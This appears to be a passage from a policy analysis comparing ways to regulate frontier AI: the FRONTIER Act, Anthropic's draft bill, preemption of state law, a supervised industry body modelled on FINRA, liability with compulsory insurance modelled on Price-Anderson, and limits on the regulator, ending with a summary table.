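The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the FRONTIER Act targets. A single set of rules saves labs from complying with dozens of different ones, but if the federal regulator is weak or captured, no state can make up for it. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general receive the labs' reports and sue for penalties. Anthropic's draft would restrict states more than the FRONTIER Act does, by stopping their legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

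Neither text is law. After the leak, Cimino said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that Anthropic would rewrite it. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's legislative record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September and, after the attack on Hugging Face, for new language on containing AI agents. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

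### An industry body under public supervision

American brokerage firms have to join FINRA, a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Members' fees pay for the staff, so FINRA can offer better salaries than government and doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. A similar body for AI could split the cost of tests that all labs can use but none wants to pay for alone. It could also hold every member to the same standard, which would weaken the pressure to cut corners.

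FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was supposed to police dealers on the Nasdaq market but was largely run by them. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. The smallest gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore 25 cents instead of 12.5 cents, which cost an investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares an extra $125. It took these two outside academics to notice the pattern, but the SEC, as a public supervisor, could then act on it. In 1996 it censured the association for failing to police the dealers, who later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

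FINRA has over 3,000 member firms, so none of them can easily dominate it. A similar body for AI might have half a dozen important members, and the leading labs would employ most of the people who understood the tests. A board with a majority of outsiders would help only if the outsiders could understand the arguments.

Courts also limit what a private body can do. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that ordered a model offline immediately would face the same objection, so the government would have to keep that emergency power. Hassabis and others have proposed an industry body for AI, but in December 2026 it was still a proposal.

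### Liability with compulsory insurance

Liability makes a lab pay for the harm it does, and compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that it can pay. Together they address externalities and the problem of judgment-proof firms. They also leave officials with less to judge than testing does, because insurers do much of that work.

Nuclear power is the usual model for compulsory AI insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an American reactor operator must buy insurance, currently about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a reason to care about the others' safety. Above that total, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides what to do. If an accident cost $100 billion, the industry would pay about a sixth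 of it. The cap made the industry possible, but it also subsidizes operators by sparing them part of the cost of the worst accidents. An AI industry that asked for compulsory insurance would probably ask for a cap as well.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil suggested that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a lab risked a much larger one that nobody could insure. Suppose a flaw has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster and a 10% chance of causing a minor accident. Charging the lab an extra $10 billion after the minor accident would cost it $1 billion on average, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. The lab or its insurer would need to have the $10 billion. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened, and labs would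 have a strong reason to hide near misses.

An insurance mandate brings its own government failures. Legislators may set the required cover too low to do much, or so high that only the largest companies can afford it. Shavell's warning also applies, because a fully insured lab may take less care if its insurer can't check on it.

No American or EU law requires frontier labs to insure against a catastrophe. Ordinary liability still applies in the United States, and Cimino says Anthropic's draft would preserve states' common law on liability. The European Commission dropped a proposed AI liability directive in 2025, but a revised EU directive on defective products, which covers software, applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. Under that directive, an injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

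### Limits on the regulator

Some safeguards can be added to almost any of these rules, and the simplest is a narrow scope. Under the FRONTIER Act, a risk counts only if the model could contribute to a catastrophe in listed ways, such as helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control, and information already public doesn't count. So an official could not lawfully suspend a model for giving answers that offended the president. But a list also excludes dangers that nobody thought of when Congress wrote it.

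The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's own procedure. A lab could challenge any other attempt in court. If the bill had been in force in June 2026, and officials had acted on these grounds when they took two models offline, they would have had to put their reasons in writing beforehand or soon afterwards. An administration could still try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason for a restriction.

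Court review protects a lab from a biased official, but it takes time, and judges know less about AI than the lab or the regulator does. A law can set how fast the court acts separately from how much it defers to the regulator. For example, a court could let a suspension begin at once, examine the evidence afresh within a week and end the suspension if the evidence was poor. Anthropic's draft instead puts the fresh examination before the suspension, and the FRONTIER Act allows only a deferential review some weeks after the suspension.

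Expiry dates require officials to justify a power again, so the people it harms don't have to prove that it should end. A 90-day order that needs a new finding for renewal will not continue out of habit, as some of the Civil Aeronautics Board's route restrictions did. However, a lab also gets a new chance to lobby every 90 days. Whole provisions can expire too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have overridden state laws for only three years. States could then have regulated again if the federal system had failed. The bill the sponsors introduced in July has no time limit on preemption or any other provision.

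Publication lets outsiders look for favouritism, such as a secretary suspending one company's models but never its rivals'. The commerce secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with secrets removed. Provisional orders would go only to Congress, within three days. The labs would have to publish their evaluators' reports, also with redactions. Some redaction is unavoidable, because a full account of how a model can be misused would show people how to misuse it, but the lab decides first what to redact. If someone in government asks, officials can review a redaction that looks too broad.

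| Design | Market failure it addresses | Government failure it risks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Information gaps | Paperwork that passes for protection | In force in California and the EU; New York from January 2027 |
| Rules for large developers | Harm from development and internal use | Supervisors who grow close to a few firms | Partly in SB 53; central to the FRONTIER Act |
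| Approval before release | Externalities, information gaps | Delay and barriers to entry | No US or EU law for frontier models |
| Outside tests with a power to block | Externalities, racing | Political misuse, poor tests | In the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft; neither is law |
| Licensed private evaluators | Information gaps | Lenient evaluators | SB 813 failed; revived in the FRONTIER Act |
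| Voluntary audits under the White House accord | Information gaps | Favouritism, no legal force | Auditors due by December 31 |
| Supervised industry body | Underfunded shared tests, racing | Control by the leading labs | Proposal only |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Externalities, judgment-proof firms | Wrong level of cover, caps that act as subsidies | Liability exists; no insurance mandate |
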